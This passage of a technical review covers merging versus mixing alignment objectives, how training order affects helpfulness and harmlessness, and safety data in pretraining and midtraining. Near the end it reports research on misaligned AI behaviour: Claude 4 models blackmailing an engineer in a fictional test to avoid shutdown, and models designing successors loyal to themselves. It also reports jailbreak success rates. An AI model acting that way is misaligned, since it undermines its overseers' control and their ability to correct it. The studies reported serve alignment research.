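| Rewarded soup | Merging | +9.60% | −0.16% |
| TSVM | Merging | +13.00% | +2.45% |
| RESM | Merging | +14.97% | +3.36% |

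The best merges beat the best mixture overall, but the Hummer mixture beat both plain averaging and rewarded soups on both models. Mixing also did better on some individual objectives. On Llama, the Hummer mixture averaged 60.35 for helpfulness, compared with 59.93 for the best merge. On Mistral, all three mixtures scored higher for honesty than any merge.

About three quarters of RESM's overall lead over the Hummer mixture on Llama came from harmlessness, which Yang and colleagues measured by averaging scores on a safety test and an over-refusal test. RESM scored slightly worse on safety (89.92 against 92.10) but much better on over-refusal (69.27 against 50.11, where higher is better), so it struck a different balance between the two rather than improving both. The Mistral results favor merging more clearly because RESM beat the Hummer mixture on both tests.

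Other comparisons also favor neither method consistently. Aakanksha and colleagues, in an earlier paper also titled *Mix Data or Merge Models?*, found that across six languages, merging generally balanced safety and general performance better than data mixing, but some merging algorithms didn't help consistently. In the AutoMixAlign experiments, adaptive mixing beat parameter averaging.

### Choosing the weights at each use

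Once developers pick the averaging weights, a merged model has one fixed balance between objectives. Some researchers instead train a single model under many reward weights and include those reward weights in its input. The same model can then answer one request with 80% of the weight on helpfulness and the next with 20%.

MAESTRO, a method from *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026), focuses training on the reward weights for which the model currently does worst. The researchers tested it across a grid of weights and compared it with training a separate model for each setting. With one particular pair of rewards, for summary quality and faithfulness to the source, MAESTRO produced nearly identical summaries at every setting, and the separately trained models varied only slightly more. The researchers explain that when two rewards barely conflict, there is little to trade off, however the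 method chooses its training weights. Adjusting the weights therefore doesn't guarantee a noticeable change in behavior.

Developers can also make the tradeoff adjustable without retraining the model. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* introduces LARA, a method that keeps the model's parameters frozen and balances reward against cost while the model generates its answer.

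Letting users choose the weights is riskier for harmlessness than for style or length, because someone seeking dangerous instructions would set the harmlessness weight to zero. Rame and colleagues support "personalization within bounds", which a developer could apply by fixing a minimum harmlessness weight that users can't go below.

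## The order of training stages

Developers who train objectives in separate stages have to decide which comes first. Training is order-dependent if the same data in a different order produces a different model. Forgetting, in which a later stage undoes part of what an earlier stage taught, can happen without order dependence. For example, even if helpfulness training undoes some harmlessness and harmlessness training undoes some helpfulness, both orders can end at the same operating point. In the ideal case, with the reference model updated between stages, they always do.

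### One step in each order

Suppose a model takes one gradient descent step on objective A and then one on objective B, with learning rate η. Let g_A and g_B be the gradients of the two losses at the starting point θ₀, and let H_A and H_B be the losses' matrices of second derivatives, which describe how each gradient changes as the parameters move.

The first step moves the parameters by −η g_A. That move changes B's gradient from g_B to about g_B − η H_B g_A, so the second step ends at

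θ_AB ≈ θ₀ − η(g_A + g_B) + η² H_B g_A.

Taking the steps in the opposite order gives

θ_BA ≈ θ₀ − η(g_A + g_B) + η² H_A g_B.

Subtracting the second result from the first leaves only the curvature terms:

θ_AB − θ_BA ≈ η²(H_B g_A − H_A g_B).

For example, suppose a model has one parameter θ that starts at 0. A's loss is ½(θ − 1)², which is lowest at 1, and B's loss is 2(θ + 1)², which is lowest at −1. At the start, the gradients are −1 for A and 4 for B, and the curvatures are 1 and 4. With η = 0.1, the formula gives a difference of 0.01 × (4 × (−1) − 1 × 4) = −0.08.

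| Training | Final θ | Loss for A | Loss for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A then B | −0.34 | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| B then A | −0.26 | 0.79 | 1.10 |
| One step on both together | −0.30 | 0.85 | 0.98 |

Each objective does better when it is trained last. The step on A moves θ to 0.1, which is farther from B's best point, so B's gradient grows from 4 to 4.4 and the step on B is larger. In the other order, the step on B increases A's gradient in the same way.

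The formula describes a single pair of small steps, and long stages can have a much larger effect. The next table uses the same two losses and learning rate.

| Schedule | Final θ, A first | Final θ, B first | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step on each | −0.34 | −0.26 | 0.08 |
| 50 steps on one, then 50 on the other | −1.00 | 0.99 | 1.99 |
| 50 steps on each, alternating | −0.74 | −0.57 | 0.17 |

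When two objectives are trained in long separate stages, with no penalty for departing from a reference model, the tradeoff is settled almost entirely in favor of the one trained last. Alternating steps between the objectives removes more than 90% of the difference that order makes. If every batch includes both objectives, there is no order to choose.

### Forecasting the effect of order

Instead of training a model in every order, developers can forecast how a swap changes some loss by taking the inner product of that loss's gradient with η²(H_B g_A − H_A g_B). The matrices H_A and H_B each have a row and a column for every parameter, so they are far too large to store, but multiplying one by a gradient takes only about twice the compute and memory of calculating a gradient.

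Rukhovich, Podolskiy and Piontkovskaya (2025), in *Commute Your Domains*, tested such forecasts on a small GPT-2 model that they pretrained on equal amounts of English and Russian. Starting from four checkpoints, they trained for 4,000 steps with extra English and 4,000 with extra Russian, in either order. Every version used the same total amount of each language. The language emphasized last generally ended with a lower loss, and the changes ranged from about 0.004 to 0.035 on losses of around 3.

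The formula gave the right direction at three of the four checkpoints, but its estimates of size were noisy. Always guessing that the last language would do better would have been right at all four. Rukhovich and colleagues point out that they trained with Adam, whereas the formula assumes plain gradient descent, and that 8,000 steps is a long way to extend a calculation about tiny steps.

In a mix with only 10% Russian, moving more of the Russian text to the end of pretraining lowered the Russian loss by 0.020 to 0.039 and raised the English loss by less than 0.004. Harmlessness data often makes up a similarly small share of a mix, so putting it late might also worsen other objectives only slightly, but two languages in pretraining are only a loose analogy for competing alignment objectives.

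The theory implies that an even mix of objectives A and B is not the best local schedule if developers care about one overall loss and swapping a little of A for a little of B changes that loss. Moving some of A earlier or later must lower the loss, and moving more lowers it further, until the model trains on one objective at a time. The argument ignores noise and doesn't determine how long each block should last. In the experiment, large shifts early in training made the model worse.

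*Commutator Memory* (Sweeney, 2026) tested the formula under conditions closer to its assumptions, using plain gradient descent and one to eight small steps on each of two sources, such as code and news. Across 18 combinations of sources and random seeds, the formula predicted the better order every time for two models and 72% of the time for a third, Qwen3-4B. Predictions based on the angle between the gradients or on their lengths were right 11% to 56% of the time.

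Sweeney could also use the formula to identify which of two finished models had trained in which order. For models that took one step on each source, this was correct in 66 of 72 cases. But when Sweeney trained both models further on the same third source, the typical difference in the predicted direction shrank to 27% of its original size after four updates and 7% after sixteen. These figures describe parameters, so a difference in behavior might fade faster or more slowly.

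Adam is a serious obstacle to using the formula in practice, because its running averages carry the first objective's gradient into the second objective's step. Sweeney explains that this makes the effect of order proportional to the learning rate η instead of η². After 20 steps with AdamW, a common version of Adam, the unmodified formula predicted the better order only 57.1% of the time.

Yang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating the Effects of Sample Training Orders for Large Language Models*, derive a similar approximation for Adam. They train a model once, save it after every batch, and calculate how each batch would have changed each saved version. For 1,000 batches this takes about a million gradient calculations, 1,000 times as many as the original run. The results can be reused to estimate the outcome of any batch order, but the method is worthwhile only for comparing a great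 many orders.

#### Predicting order from mixtures

Another approach is to learn from finished training runs which data help which tasks, and order the stages accordingly. In *A Helps B While B Hurts A*, Siboni and Rostami (2026) generated eight types of question from neuroscience papers and fine-tuned models on many mixtures of them. They used the results to build a "transfer map", which estimates how much training on each type of question raises or lowers accuracy on every other type.

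The effect of training on one question type and testing on another can change when the two types are swapped. Training Qwen3-32B on definitions instead of an average question type raised its accuracy by 5.3 percentage points on multi-hop questions, which require combining two pieces of evidence. Training it on multi-hop questions lowered its accuracy on definitions by 1.2 points.

Siboni and Rostami used 99 further runs to test whether the map also predicts the effect of order. Each run trained a model on two types of question, either in two blocks or shuffled together, and they measured accuracy on a third type. They predicted that putting the more helpful type last would raise accuracy by half the difference between the two types' effects in the map.

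The prediction held for one of five pairs. When the models trained on definitions and on critiques of research methods, putting the definitions last raised multi-hop accuracy by 8.2 to 9.6 points at three model sizes, compared with predictions of 7.2 to 8.3 points. Three other pairs showed no clear effect, and in the fifth, putting the supposedly better type last lowered accuracy by 5.5 points.

Shuffling was not always the safest choice either. The 4-billion-parameter model scored 7.75 points higher when trained with definitions last than when trained on the same examples in shuffled order. In the pair that contradicted the map, the order the map favored scored 3.8 points lower than shuffling. The map treats a mixture as an unordered set, so it contains no information about whether a type of question works better early or late in training.

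The learning rate also affects how much the last block matters. In most of these runs, the learning rate fell toward zero during training, so training on the last block changed the model less. When the researchers kept the rate constant, the effect of putting definitions last grew from 9.6 to 15.1 points. Raising the learning rate again at the start of each stage would restore some of the last stage's influence.

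### Safety and helpfulness in tool-using agents

None of these forecasts involved harmlessness. Plaut (2026), in *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, trained models for safety and helpfulness in both orders. The models acted as agents, carrying out tasks by calling software tools. The test, ToolEmu, has 144 tasks and uses another model to simulate the tools' responses.

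Most of the requests are legitimate but easy to carry out dangerously. In one, a user asks to increase a patient's dose of metformin, a diabetes drug, but doesn't give the new dose. Qwen 2.5 7B guessed 1,500 mg twice a day and changed the patient's record. After safety training, it asked the user to confirm the new dose.

Plaut used four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Mistral NeMo 12B and Phi 4. Their developers had already given them safety training, but all four scored poorly on safety because they tended to act at the first opportunity instead of looking for missing information.

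To create training data, Plaut ran 27 models on every task. Two judge models scored each attempt from 0 to 3, separately for helpfulness and safety. A DPO pair was two attempts at the same task whose scores differed by at least 2. Plaut then trained each of the four models in five ways: on safety pairs alone, on helpfulness pairs alone, on safety pairs then helpfulness pairs, on helpfulness pairs then safety pairs, and on pairs ranked by the average of the two scores. In the two-stage runs, the second stage used the model from the first stage as its reference model.

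The whole experiment ran with three random seeds, each of which split the tasks into 72 for training and 72 for testing. The judge that scored a trained model was never the one that had scored its training data. The table gives averages over the four models, both judges and all three seeds, with β = 0.05.

| Training | Helpfulness | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.22 | 1.35 |
| Helpfulness only | 2.21 | 1.48 |
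| Safety only | 1.48 | 2.39 |
| Safety, then helpfulness | 1.62 | 2.24 |
| Helpfulness, then safety | 1.58 | 2.13 |
| Both together | 1.67 | 2.13 |

Plaut had expected helpfulness training to destroy most of the safety gain, as it often does in chatbots. To measure how much survived, the study compares each result with the two models trained on a single objective. For safety, this gives (2.24 − 1.48) / (2.39 − 1.48), or 84%. The average was also 84% with β = 0.1, and results for individual models ranged from 64% to 105%. On average, only 11% of the helpfulness gain survived safety training with β = 0.05, and only 4% with β = 0.1.

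The two orders ended with similar scores, although these figures may suggest strong order dependence. Their average scores differed by 0.04 for helpfulness and 0.11 for safety. With β = 0.1, the differences were 0.13 and 0.07. Safety training dominated whether it came first or last. If the last stage had always dominated, neither objective's gain would have survived later training on the other.

#### One tradeoff line

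Across all the training setups, gains in safety came with roughly proportional losses in helpfulness. A straight line fit the results with R² = 0.77, and training on both objectives together only produced another point near that line.

The models could have learned better behavior from their data. GPT-5.1, one of the 27 models that supplied attempts, averaged 2.54 for helpfulness and 2.35 for safety. An agent can score 3 on both by using its tools to find a safe approach and then completing the task. Helpfulness and safety scores were almost uncorrelated across the attempts used for training (R² = 0.01), so the line was not built into the data.

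Joint training may have failed because it had too little data. Few pairs differed by 2 points in their average score, so the joint datasets had only 2,093 and 3,580 pairs, compared with 10,000 to 13,000 for each single objective. Plaut repeated the joint data three times to compensate, but acknowledges that repeating examples is not as good as having more of them.

#### Did the helpfulness training work?

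Plaut also cautions that the study covers one benchmark, one training method (DPO with LoRA) and four models that are far from the state of the art. The study doesn't explain why safety persisted. The penalty for departing from the safety-trained reference model is not enough to explain this, because the first stage had the same kind of penalty and still changed the models much more.

Plaut doubts that the helpfulness training was simply ineffective but could not rule it out. The scores make this a serious concern, because helpfulness training alone left average helpfulness unchanged. A lack of room for improvement can't fully explain that result, since helpfulness training recovered only 0.14 points after safety training had lowered the average by 0.73.

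The rule for choosing pairs may have contributed. An agent that completes a task rashly typically scores 3 for helpfulness and 0 or 1 for safety. An agent that notices missing information and offers the user clear options typically scores 2 for helpfulness and 3 for safety. The safety data could include many pairs that preferred asking to acting rashly. The helpfulness data would usually exclude pairs with the opposite preference, because their helpfulness scores differ by only 1, which is below the required minimum. Helpfulness training would then have had few examples that taught a cautious agent to stop asking. Lowering the minimum difference to 1 would test this explanation.

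### Four pairs of objectives

Bhandari and colleagues also trained with DPO in two stages, but compared four pairs of objectives. Two pairs, from Anthropic's data and the public dataset PKU-SafeRLHF, combined harmlessness with helpfulness. A third, from HelpSteer2, combined verbosity (how much detail an answer gives) with coherence. The last, from UltraFeedback, combined instruction following with honesty. They trained one model, with one random seed, in both orders for each pair.

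The table uses the same measure as before, the share of held-out pairs on which training had shifted the model toward the preferred answer.

| Data | Order | First objective after stage 1 | First objective after stage 2 | Second objective after stage 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Harmlessness, helpfulness | 67.0% | 61.4% | 57.8% |
| Anthropic | Helpfulness, harmlessness | 66.1% | 55.4% | 59.7% |
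| PKU-SafeRLHF | Harmlessness, helpfulness | 95.6% | 95.9% | 58.7% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Helpfulness, harmlessness | 67.3% | 57.4% | 95.4% |
| HelpSteer2 | Verbosity, coherence | 86.1% | 80.1% | 59.8% |
| HelpSteer2 | Coherence, verbosity | 66.0% | 57.0% | 83.9% |
| UltraFeedback | Instructions, honesty | 85.1% | 87.8% | 86.0% |
| UltraFeedback | Honesty, instructions | 82.4% | 84.1% | 87.9% |

The results ranged from substantial forgetting to mutual benefit. With Anthropic's data, scores on each objective fell when training switched to the other, and helpfulness fell about twice as much as harmlessness. With UltraFeedback, scores on each objective rose during training on the other. Training on honesty alone raised the instruction-following score to 85.8%.

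Averages can hide some of the forgetting. On PKU-SafeRLHF, harmlessness training raised the average margin by which the model had shifted toward the more helpful answers from 0.62 to 1.23, but the share of pairs with any shift in that direction fell by 9.9 percentage points. Large gains on some pairs must have outweighed losses on many others. On Anthropic's data, harmlessness training did the most damage to the helpfulness pairs that the model had ranked most confidently.

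As in Plaut's study, the final scores depended less on order than one might expect from the forgetting. On Anthropic's data, training on harmlessness first gave slightly better final scores for both harmlessness (61.4% against 59.7%) and helpfulness (57.8% against 55.4%). Across all four datasets, the largest difference between the two orders was 3.8 points, for verbosity. With at most 1,000 test pairs per objective and a single seed, differences of this size could be due to chance.

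#### Forgetting with gradients at right angles

Bhandari and colleagues measured the angle between the two objectives' gradients five to eight times during each second stage. The average cosine was between −0.007 and +0.028 in all eight runs, so the gradients were almost at right angles, even when the model was forgetting. They conclude that opposing gradients were probably not the main cause of the forgetting. They call the evidence suggestive because they measured gradients only for the added LoRA parameters and compared each gradient with one from a fixed batch.

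Forgetting can occur even when the cosine between two gradients is near zero. For example, suppose a model has two parameters, x and y, that both start at 0, and that A's loss is ½(x − 1)² and B's is ½x² + 10y. The gradients start at (−1, 0) and (0, 10), which are at right angles. With a learning rate of 0.1, a step on A raises x to 0.1 and lowers A's loss from 0.5 to 0.405. B's gradient is now (0.1, 10), so the cosine between the gradients is about −0.01. But a step on B then reduces x to 0.09, which undoes almost a tenth of A's progress, and further steps on B would undo most of the rest. The cosine stays small because nearly all of B's gradient is in the y direction, which has no effect on A's loss.

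Small negative cosines could therefore add up over the roughly 281 steps in each stage with Anthropic's data. Noise from individual batches could also hide a stronger conflict. The researchers could distinguish these explanations from the drift they suspect by averaging the gradients over many batches and adding up the predicted change in the first objective's loss from each update.

### Why harmlessness persists better

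Plaut scored what agents did on new tasks, while Bhandari and colleagues calculated probabilities for fixed answers without having the model write any. Applying Plaut's survival formula to both makes the results easier to compare. The table leaves out UltraFeedback because its objectives reinforced each other.

| Experiment | Objective with the larger initial gain | Share that survived | Other objective | Share that survived |
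|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plaut, β = 0.05 | Safety | 84% | Helpfulness | 11% |
| Plaut, β = 0.1 | Safety | 84% | Helpfulness | 4% |
| Bhandari, PKU-SafeRLHF | Harmlessness | 101% | Helpfulness | 38% |
| Bhandari, HelpSteer2 | Verbosity | 85% | Coherence | 39% |
| Bhandari, Anthropic data | Harmlessness | 78% | Helpfulness | 62% |

In every row of the table, the objective that improved more when trained first was also better retained after later training. Bhandari and colleagues attribute much of the pattern to signal strength, the size of the preference data's effect. Many harmlessness pairs in PKU-SafeRLHF contrast a refusal with a clearly unsafe answer, an easy distinction to learn. Training on them raised the harmlessness score by 45.6 points, compared with 17.3 for helpfulness. In Anthropic's data, the gains were almost equal, at 17.0 and 16.1 points, and the gap in retention was the smallest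 in the table.

Neither of HelpSteer2's objectives concerns safety, yet verbosity, the one with the stronger signal, persisted about as well as safety did in Plaut's agents. This suggests that harmlessness may persist because it is often easy to teach, rather than because models are especially prone to retain it.

When the objective with the stronger signal came first, it may have survived because the model had learned it thoroughly or because the second stage was too weak to change much. These experiments can't fully separate the two explanations, since the weaker objective always followed the stronger one in those runs. Researchers could separate them by training several models on harmlessness to different degrees and then giving them all the same helpfulness training.

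The content of the second dataset matters too. The preferred answers in PKU-SafeRLHF's helpfulness data are mostly benign, so training on them is unlikely to make the model harmful. Safety training can reduce helpfulness more directly, because an agent that stops to ask a question has not yet completed the task.

Harmlessness doesn't always persist through later training. In Xu and colleagues' two-stage test, helpfulness training on the unfiltered data undid much of the earlier harmlessness training. Plaut also cites several studies in which fine-tuning on harmless data made chatbots more willing to answer dangerous requests, but says the agent results don't contradict them because the setting is different. A developer therefore can't assume that early safety training will last unless they test it with the specific data used in later stages.

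### One mixed stage or several

Developers of large models have made opposite choices about how to order reinforcement learning. Two reports from December 2025 describe these choices, one for DeepSeek-V3.2, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and the other for Nemotron-Cascade, from the chipmaker NVIDIA. Developers can also change the order of training before fine-tuning begins.

| | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Nemotron-Cascade |
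|---|---|---|
| Arrangement | One stage for reasoning, agent tasks and human preferences | Separate stages for human preferences, instruction following, mathematics, programming and software engineering, in that order |
| Main reason | Balances performance across areas and avoids the forgetting common in multi-stage training | Simplifies the engineering and lets developers choose settings for each area |

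DeepSeek first trained specialist models for different areas and used their answers as training data for the main model. It mixed the areas only afterwards, in a stage that used GRPO.

NVIDIA's reasons are mostly practical. Answers in different areas vary greatly in length and checking time. A program can verify the answer to a mathematics problem almost at once, but checking a software fix may require running a set of tests. If both are in the same batch, the faster task has to wait for the slower one.

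NVIDIA reports that later training stages rarely lowered the scores from earlier ones and sometimes raised them. It also found that starting with human preferences improved the model's later reasoning. Its researchers argue that a model forgets less during reinforcement learning than during supervised fine-tuning because it learns from its own answers, so useful old behavior keeps appearing and earning rewards. The DPO experiments can't test this argument, because DPO trains on a fixed set of answers.

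Each arrangement poses a risk to the balance between helpfulness and harmlessness. In a mixed stage, an objective with small gradients or nearly constant rewards can have little effective weight. In separate stages, each objective gets the whole batch, but a later stage doesn't directly protect earlier objectives unless its rewards happen to favor them. The two reports don't show which risk is greater, because the models differ in size, data and starting point, and both companies justify their choices mainly by general performance and engineering. To compare the arrangements directly, researchers could train two copies of one model on the same prompts and rewards, one with the objectives mixed and the other in stages, then measure harmful compliance and over-refusal in both.

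Developers can also combine the two approaches by repeating some of the earlier data in a later stage. When Xu and colleagues did this with harmlessness data, the model forgot less but also gained less helpfulness, so developers still have to choose a data ratio.

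## Safety data in pretraining and midtraining

Developers can also introduce safety data before fine-tuning, during pretraining or midtraining. If early training set a balance between objectives that was hard to change later, it would largely determine the operating point before developers collected any preference data. The safety training that persisted in Plaut's agents doesn't show whether this happens, because it came after pretraining.

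Early safety data can help. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) reports that building safety into pretraining from the start cut the attack success rate on standard tests from 38.8% to 8.4%. This result doesn't show whether the data has to be added that early.

### Choosing when to start

Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, reused three kinds of data from that work:

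- harmful web pages, rewritten to keep the facts but explain the danger
- harmful requests paired with refusals, which often include a reason or a safe alternative
- harmful text with a special warning tag inserted at random, after about one token in 20

They trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens, and introduced the safety data at the start, after 20% of training, after 60%, or never. Until the safety data was introduced, each model trained only on text that had passed a safety filter. They then gave every model the same instruction tuning, which included some safety examples, and finally fine-tuned it for one pass on school mathematics.

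The researchers generated answers in two ways. Ordinary sampling picks each token from the ten most likely ones. SafeBeam develops ten candidate answers at once and repeatedly discards the half to which the model assigns the highest probability of being followed by the warning tag. The table shows which starting points gave the lowest attack success.

| Test | Ordinary sampling | SafeBeam |
|---|---|---|
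| After pretraining | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After instruction tuning | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After fine-tuning on mathematics | 0% or 20% | 0% |
| Prompts with an optimized jailbreak suffix | Little difference | 20% or 60% |

The paper describes the result after mathematics fine-tuning in slightly different ways. Its abstract recommends starting between 20% and 60%, but only a 20% start fits every description. Under ordinary sampling, the model that had seen only filtered text was the least safe after pretraining, perhaps because a model that has never encountered harmful material doesn't recognize what it should refuse.

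The best time to introduce safety data depends on the sampling method because the two methods rely on different things the model has learned. SafeBeam needs a reliable link between harmful content and the tag, and an early start gives the model longer to learn it. The models' internal activations support this explanation, since a simple classifier could use them to separate safe from unsafe text most cleanly when tagged data had been present from the start. A later start worked better against jailbreak suffixes, however, which complicates the explanation. Ordinary sampling doesn't use the tag to filter answers, so safety depends on what the model tends to write. Sam and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that a model benefits from learning general language and facts first, and that very early safety data may teach shallow rules instead.

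Under ordinary sampling, starting safety data at 0% or 20% slightly improved compliance with harmless requests. With SafeBeam, these early starts modestly raised over-refusal, but more of the remaining answers were helpful. Average scores on ability tests were 37.2% for a start at 0%, 36.7% at 20%, 35.6% at 60% and 36.1% for filtered text alone, so there was no sign that early safety data made the models less capable. *Can Native Safety Travel?* (2026), however, reports that its safety-pretrained model scored substantially lower on ability tests than a standard model trained to imitate it, though safety-pretrained models kept their safety much better under later fine-tuning.

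#### Timing or amount

Starting earlier also means using more safety data in total. Safety data was in the mix for all 600 billion tokens when it started at 0%, for the last 480 billion when it started at 20%, and for the last 240 billion when it started at 60%. Sam and colleagues argue that timing must also matter, because more safety data did not consistently make the models safer.

That doesn't follow, because an intermediate amount of safety data could be best whatever the timing. When Fang and colleagues increased the share of safety data in fine-tuning, the rate of harmful answers first fell and then rose. The error bars also seem to cover repeated sampling of answers, not repeated pretraining runs, so some of the differences between starting points could be chance.

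Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026), in *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, ran the missing control using text about music instead of safety data. They divided up to 300 million tokens of this text between pretraining and a later stage devoted to music, and every model saw each token exactly once. They then fine-tuned the models on chemistry and measured how well the models still predicted music text.

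Moving more of the music data into pretraining made the models worse at music just before the chemistry stage but better after it. Feng and colleagues conclude that the best split lies between the extremes, because the developer must balance learning the material well now against keeping it later. In another experiment, they continued the music stage until the models stopped improving. Models with and without early exposure then performed almost the same, but those with early exposure forgot less during chemistry training. A safety test run right after post-training could miss such a difference.

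Most of these models had only 135 million parameters, although the same pattern appeared at 1 billion. The experiments support the idea that early data has a longer-lasting effect, but music text has no equivalent of over-refusal, so they can't show how early data would affect the balance between helpfulness and harmlessness.

### The case for alignment midtraining

Pretraining a model again for each new safety idea is expensive. Alignment midtraining is cheaper because it starts from a finished base model. Before ordinary chat training, developers train that model on documents, such as news articles, essays and stories, that describe how an AI behaves and why.

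Proponents of adding safety data before fine-tuning argue that fine-tuning examples rarely show the reason for a behavior. An assistant that recommends a cheap product might care about the user's budget or about that particular brand, and the example fits both motives equally well. The documents a model trains on before fine-tuning could determine which motive it learns.

*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest version of this claim, and *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) describes and partly reproduces that work. One model is trained on documents that connect a liking for cream cheese with affordability, and another on documents that connect it with America. Fine-tuning then teaches both models the same preference for cream cheese. If the claim is right, the first model should favor affordable things in general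 and the second should become more pro-American.

To test whether the documents really change what fine-tuning teaches, Baines and colleagues calculated

(gain from fine-tuning after midtraining) − (gain from fine-tuning without midtraining).

A positive result means that the two stages together have a larger effect than the sum of their separate effects. Without subtracting those separate effects, documents that only make a model more pro-American would look like a success. Across six models and two values, the result was clearly positive in six of the 12 cases, marginal in one and indistinguishable from zero in five. Llama had the strongest effect for America and none for affordability. The same fine-tuning data can therefore teach different values after different midtraining, but not reliably.

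#### Documents about well-behaved AIs

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's behavior depends on the text about AI in its training data. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models and asked them to choose between two actions in thousands of scenarios. In one scenario, an AI designing its successor can make the new AI loyal either to the developers' goals or to the old AI's goals.

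With ordinary web text, the base model chose the misaligned action 45% of the time. Filtering out most discussion of AI lowered the rate to 31%. Adding documents about well-behaved AIs, which made up about 1% of the training data, lowered it to 9%. The rate also fell from 40% to 6% on questions for which the team had written no documents.

All the models then received the same SFT and DPO. With a system prompt asking for a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, the ordinary model still chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained on the added documents. The post-training included about 150,000 safety examples for SFT and 26,000 for DPO, but these mostly concerned misuse and toxic content and barely covered deception and the pursuit of power, which were the subject of the tests.

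The documents also worked when added late. When Tice and colleagues added them only in the last 1% of base-model training, using about a tenth as much synthetic text, the misaligned rate after post-training was 15.2%, compared with 13.2% when they added them throughout. Average ability scores fell by 2 to 4 percentage points in the models with added documents. The team trained only one model per condition, so it couldn't measure how much these figures vary between runs.

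Anthropic reached a similar view after Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer in a fictional scenario to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, attribute this mainly to a gap in safety training, which had consisted almost entirely of chat without tools. They argue that in an unfamiliar setting, the model fell back on what it had learned about AIs in pretraining, including from science fiction. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude, which fits this explanation.

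Researchers trained base models on documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's description of the character it wants Claude to have) and on stories about admirable AIs. The models' blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. The improvement lasted through reinforcement learning, but that training also rewarded harmlessness, so it did not test whether the improvement would survive training that worked against it.

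Data added later in training can fill the same gap. Kutasov and colleagues fine-tuned Sonnet 4 on only 3 million tokens of chats in which it advised users about ethical dilemmas. The model's average rate of misbehavior across three scenarios, including blackmail, fell from 22% to about 1%.

#### Confining bad behavior to one context

Midtraining might also help a model learn the useful part of a flawed dataset without the rest. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) trained a 120-billion-parameter model on documents about a "quarantine" mode, marked by a newly invented token, in which AIs may misbehave for research. They then fine-tuned the model on dangerous advice, some of it in German or in verse, with a system prompt that placed the model in quarantine.

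Outside quarantine, the model gave risky advice 21% of the time, compared with 49% for a model trained with the same prompts but without the documents. It still picked up the writing styles. But the method did not work reliably on the 30-billion and 550-billion-parameter versions, and prompts resembling the quarantine prompts brought back some of the bad behavior. A simpler method was to tell the model during fine-tuning that it was a harmful assistant, then drop that instruction afterwards. This reduced risky advice further.

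### Profit or the charter

Baines and colleagues built a setting where they could control exactly how much the fine-tuning data revealed about motive. A model assigns crews to trading voyages in an invented world. It can either follow a charter or maximize profit by choosing the cheapest crew. The charter sets out who qualifies and who goes first, for example the crew with the fewest voyages that year, without mentioning cost.

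The team midtrained base models on documents about dispatchers who follow the charter, documents about dispatchers who maximize profit, or unrelated text as a control. After general instruction tuning, they fine-tuned each model on 8,192 assignments. In ambiguous assignments, the crew required by the charter was also the cheapest, so the right answer was consistent with either motive. The tests used voyages where the two motives led to different crews.

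When the fine-tuning data contained only ambiguous examples, the largest model, GLM-4.5-Air, followed the charter 90% of the time after charter midtraining and chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time after profit midtraining. Because the fine-tuning data was identical in both cases, this strongly supports the proponents' central claim.

The researchers then replaced 164 of the 8,192 examples, or 2%, with assignments in which the model chose profit over the charter. The charter-trained model now followed the charter only 13% of the time. The table compares this result with those of other models.

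| Model | Charter midtraining, ambiguous data | Control, ambiguous data | Charter midtraining, 2% contrary | Control, 2% contrary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 65% | 22% | 9% | 8% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 75% | 43% | 5% | 10% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 90% | 37% | 13% | 5% |

More midtraining provided little protection. With about five times as many tokens, GLM-4.5-Air followed the charter 89% of the time with ambiguous data and 17% with the contrary examples. No amount of midtraining affected the smallest model, Gemma 3 4B.

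#### Why 2% of the data can be enough

Only the contrary examples, which made up 2% of the data, gave evidence about which motive to adopt, because the other 8,028 examples fit both motives equally well. Once the model answered those 8,028 correctly, they would have produced little gradient, so the effective weight of the contrary examples was probably far above 2%.

A rough check is to treat midtraining as a prior belief and fine-tuning as evidence, as in the ideal case. In the control model, the contrary examples lowered the charter rate from 37% to 5%, which divides the odds of following the charter by about 11. The same division would lower the charter-trained model's rate from 90% to about 45%. Its rate fell to 13%, so the contrary examples had a much larger effect than this simple calculation predicts.

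The picture fits the results better when the added examples favor the charter. When the researchers added 164 such examples, the control model's rate of choosing profit fell from 55% to 9%, which cut its odds by a factor of about 12. The same factor would take the profit-trained model from 92% to about 48%, close to the measured 46%. That model still chose profit slightly more often than the charter (46% against 38%) and far more often than the control model did, although Baines and colleagues describe the preference as reversed in both directions. Profit may be easier to restore because "pick the cheapest" is a simpler rule than a charter with several conditions. Most conditions had only one training run, so the asymmetry could also be partly chance.

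Midtraining offered more protection when the team reproduced another experiment from *Model Spec Midtraining*, which measured harmful actions by AI agents. With no contrary examples, Qwen2.5-32B misbehaved 6% of the time after midtraining and fine-tuning, and 44% after fine-tuning alone. With 2% contrary examples, the rates were 31% and 65%. With 20%, the midtrained model's rate was 67%, about the same as before either kind of training. Qwen3-32B returned to its starting rate only when 80% of the examples were contrary. The original paper found a flatter curve, but its curve for Qwen2.5 began at about 50%, so the rate had less room to rise.

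Ordinary conversation didn't reveal the change in the dispatch models. After the 2% of contrary examples, the charter-trained model could still recite the charter, and it claimed to prefer rules over profit about as often as before. But its assignments had become more sensitive to price, and it followed the charter less as doing so became more expensive. Developers who only ask a model about its values could miss a large shift in its behavior.

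#### Rules that fine-tuning never shows

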